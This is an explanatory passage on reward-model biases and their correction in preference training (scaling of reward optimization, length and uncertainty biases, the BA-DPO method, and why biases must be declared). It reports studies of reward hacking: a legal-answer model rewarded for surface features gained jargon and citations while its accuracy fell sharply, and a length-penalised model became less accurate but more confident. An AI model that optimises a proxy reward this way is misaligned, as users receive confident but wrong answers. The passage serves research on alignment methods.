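Simply collecting more data has a limited effect, according to Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*. They repeated the gold-model design with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and up to 300,000 comparisons. The gain in quality grew roughly in proportion to

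√(the smaller of log M and K),

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the permitted KL divergence from the base model. Even if the language model could move as far as it liked, going from 10,000 comparisons to 100 million would increase the gain by only about 41%. The formula also implies that K should grow with log M. A developer who lets the model move further than that gains nothing and risks overoptimisation.

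*Better Call Reward* (2026) trained a model to answer legal questions, rewarding it for surface features. As the reward rose during training, the answers gained citations and legal jargon and grew by an average of 86 words, but accuracy on 320 test questions fell by 43 percentage points. The model got 141 questions wrong that it had previously got right, and 4 right that it had previously got wrong.

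Leading reward models learn from far better data, but they still have biases. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models, four of them at or near the top of a public ranking. For school mathematics problems, they compared an incorrect answer with a short correct one and a long correct one. An older reward model favoured long answers, but several newer ones were more likely to choose the wrong answer when the correct one was long. Their developers had selected training data to remove the preference for length, and seem to have overcorrected. All five models also penalised uncertainty. When a correct answer began with a phrase such as "I'm not entirely sure", their accuracy fell by an average of 22.6%.

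*Alignment Tampering* (Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee, 2026) found that training can also amplify a bias annotators don't care about, if that bias accompanies better answers.

### A correction for declared biases

Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi (2026), in *BA-DPO*, propose a version of DPO that separates an answer's quality from annotators' liking for a particular feature. The developer first declares the feature, such as length. The method then assumes that

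P(annotator k prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B) + bias of k × (f(A) − f(B))))),

where f is 1 for an answer with the feature and 0 for one without it. The language model learns only the reward r, and the method estimates the biases separately.

Accounting for an annotator's bias changes how much the reward model learns from each choice. Suppose an annotator has a bias of 1 towards long answers, and the model initially scores two answers equally. If the annotator picks the longer one, the choice gets a weight of 0.27, because the bias already explains much of it. If the annotator picks the shorter one despite the bias, the weight is 0.73. The weight is 0.5 when both answers are long or neither is.

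In a first test, Ferrara and colleagues added signatures to the answers in a public dataset, using first names that suggested a woman or a man, and a Black or a white person. On average, the sixty simulated annotators favoured women's and Black people's names. The base models used each kind of name about half the time. After ordinary DPO, they gave women's names a probability of about 96% and Black people's names about 99%. BA-DPO removed 81–95% of this shift without lowering the quality score from a separate reward model. Using a single bias for all annotators worked about as well as using a separate one for each, so the method doesn't require records of who made each choice.

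This test favoured the method, since the simulated annotators chose according to the same formula that BA-DPO assumes. The second test used MultiPref, a dataset with 30,847 judgements from 227 real annotators. An answer counted as long if it had at least 1.5 times as many words as the other. The table compares DPO, BA-DPO with a single shared bias, and R-DPO, an earlier method that penalises length directly. The "gap" is how much better a trained model predicts annotators' choices when the answers differ in length than when their lengths are similar. A large gap suggests the model has learned the annotators' preference for longer answers.

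| Method | Tokens added, 0.5-billion model | Gap | Tokens added, 8-billion model | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 96 | 0.126 | 68 | 0.095 |
| BA-DPO | 53 | 0.019 | 34 | 0.034 |
| R-DPO | 22 | −0.040 | 8 | −0.038 |

BA-DPO removed about half of the extra length and most of the gap. Ferrara and colleagues say R-DPO overcorrected, because its negative gap shows a preference for short answers, but a slightly negative gap could be correct. If annotators like length for its own sake, a model without this bias should predict their choices less well when the lengths differ. The quality scores don't show whether R-DPO overcorrected either, because the reward model that produced them tended to score longer answers higher.

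BA-DPO leaves undeclared biases in place, and correcting one feature can make another worse. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a small Llama model with a length penalty. Its average answer shrank from 204 to 170 tokens, but its accuracy on open trivia questions fell from 56% to 41% and it expressed slightly more confidence. Training without the penalty neither lowered accuracy nor raised confidence. A likely reason is that a length penalty discourages a model from expressing doubt, which reward models tend to penalise anyway.

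Tests of the reward model alone can miss this kind of failure, because it appears only in the answers of a language model trained on the corrected scores. Lamparth and colleagues reviewed 30 published works on correcting such biases, and none gave enough evidence to show that a bias had been removed without another replacing it. Ferrara and colleagues examined trained language models, but their main measures didn't include confidence or factual accuracy.

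### Why someone has to declare what counts as bias

BA-DPO needs a declared feature because preference data can't distinguish a bias that all annotators share from a real difference in quality. Suppose two annotators compare answers that differ only in length. The first picks the longer one 82% of the time and the second picks it 62% of the time. In log-odds, these rates are 1.5 and 0.5. Each row of the table explains them perfectly:

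| Explanation | Real value of length | First annotator's bias | Second annotator's bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length is valuable | 1.0 | +0.5 | −0.5 |
| Length has some value | 0.4 | +1.1 | +0.1 |
| Length is worthless | 0 | +1.5 | +0.5 |

The data show that the first annotator's bias is 1.0 higher than the second's. But raising both biases by the same amount and lowering the value of length to match changes none of the predicted choices. Ferrara and colleagues prove that this holds for any number of annotators, so more comparisons wouldn't help identify the right explanation. The choice of explanation still makes a big difference to the trained model. If the base model gave the longer answer half the time, training at β = 10 would leave that rate at 50% under the last explanation but raise it to 98% under the middle one.

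By default, BA-DPO aims to keep the feature as common as it was in the base model. This assumes the base model's rate is neutral, so any bias it already has will remain. A developer can set a target rate instead. For the signatures, 50% is easy to defend. No such number exists for length, because some questions need long answers.

Even with automatic methods, someone has to decide which features a reward model should ignore. *BiasReducer* (2026) ranks features by how much they influence a reward model's scores, then reduces the influence of those it selects. It raised the average results of five reward models on three tests of bias by 7 to 18 percentage points. But a feature such as accuracy can rank highly because it matters, so the ranking alone doesn't show which features to reduce.

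Controlled rewriting shows whether people like a feature when the content stays the same, which ordinary comparisons can't, but it doesn't show whether they are right to like it. A list can make an answer easier to read, but it can also break up an argument that needs continuous prose. Bharadwaj and colleagues treated structure as a bias even though people chose structured answers about as often as the reward models did. A developer who wanted to match people's choices would not have corrected the models' preference for structure.

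Questions with known answers allow a firmer standard. Fein and colleagues stated in advance that a reward model should rank a direct correct answer first, then a hesitant correct one, then a hesitant wrong one, and a confident wrong one last. This ranking is also a value judgement, but it is explicit, so others can dispute it and test reward models against it.
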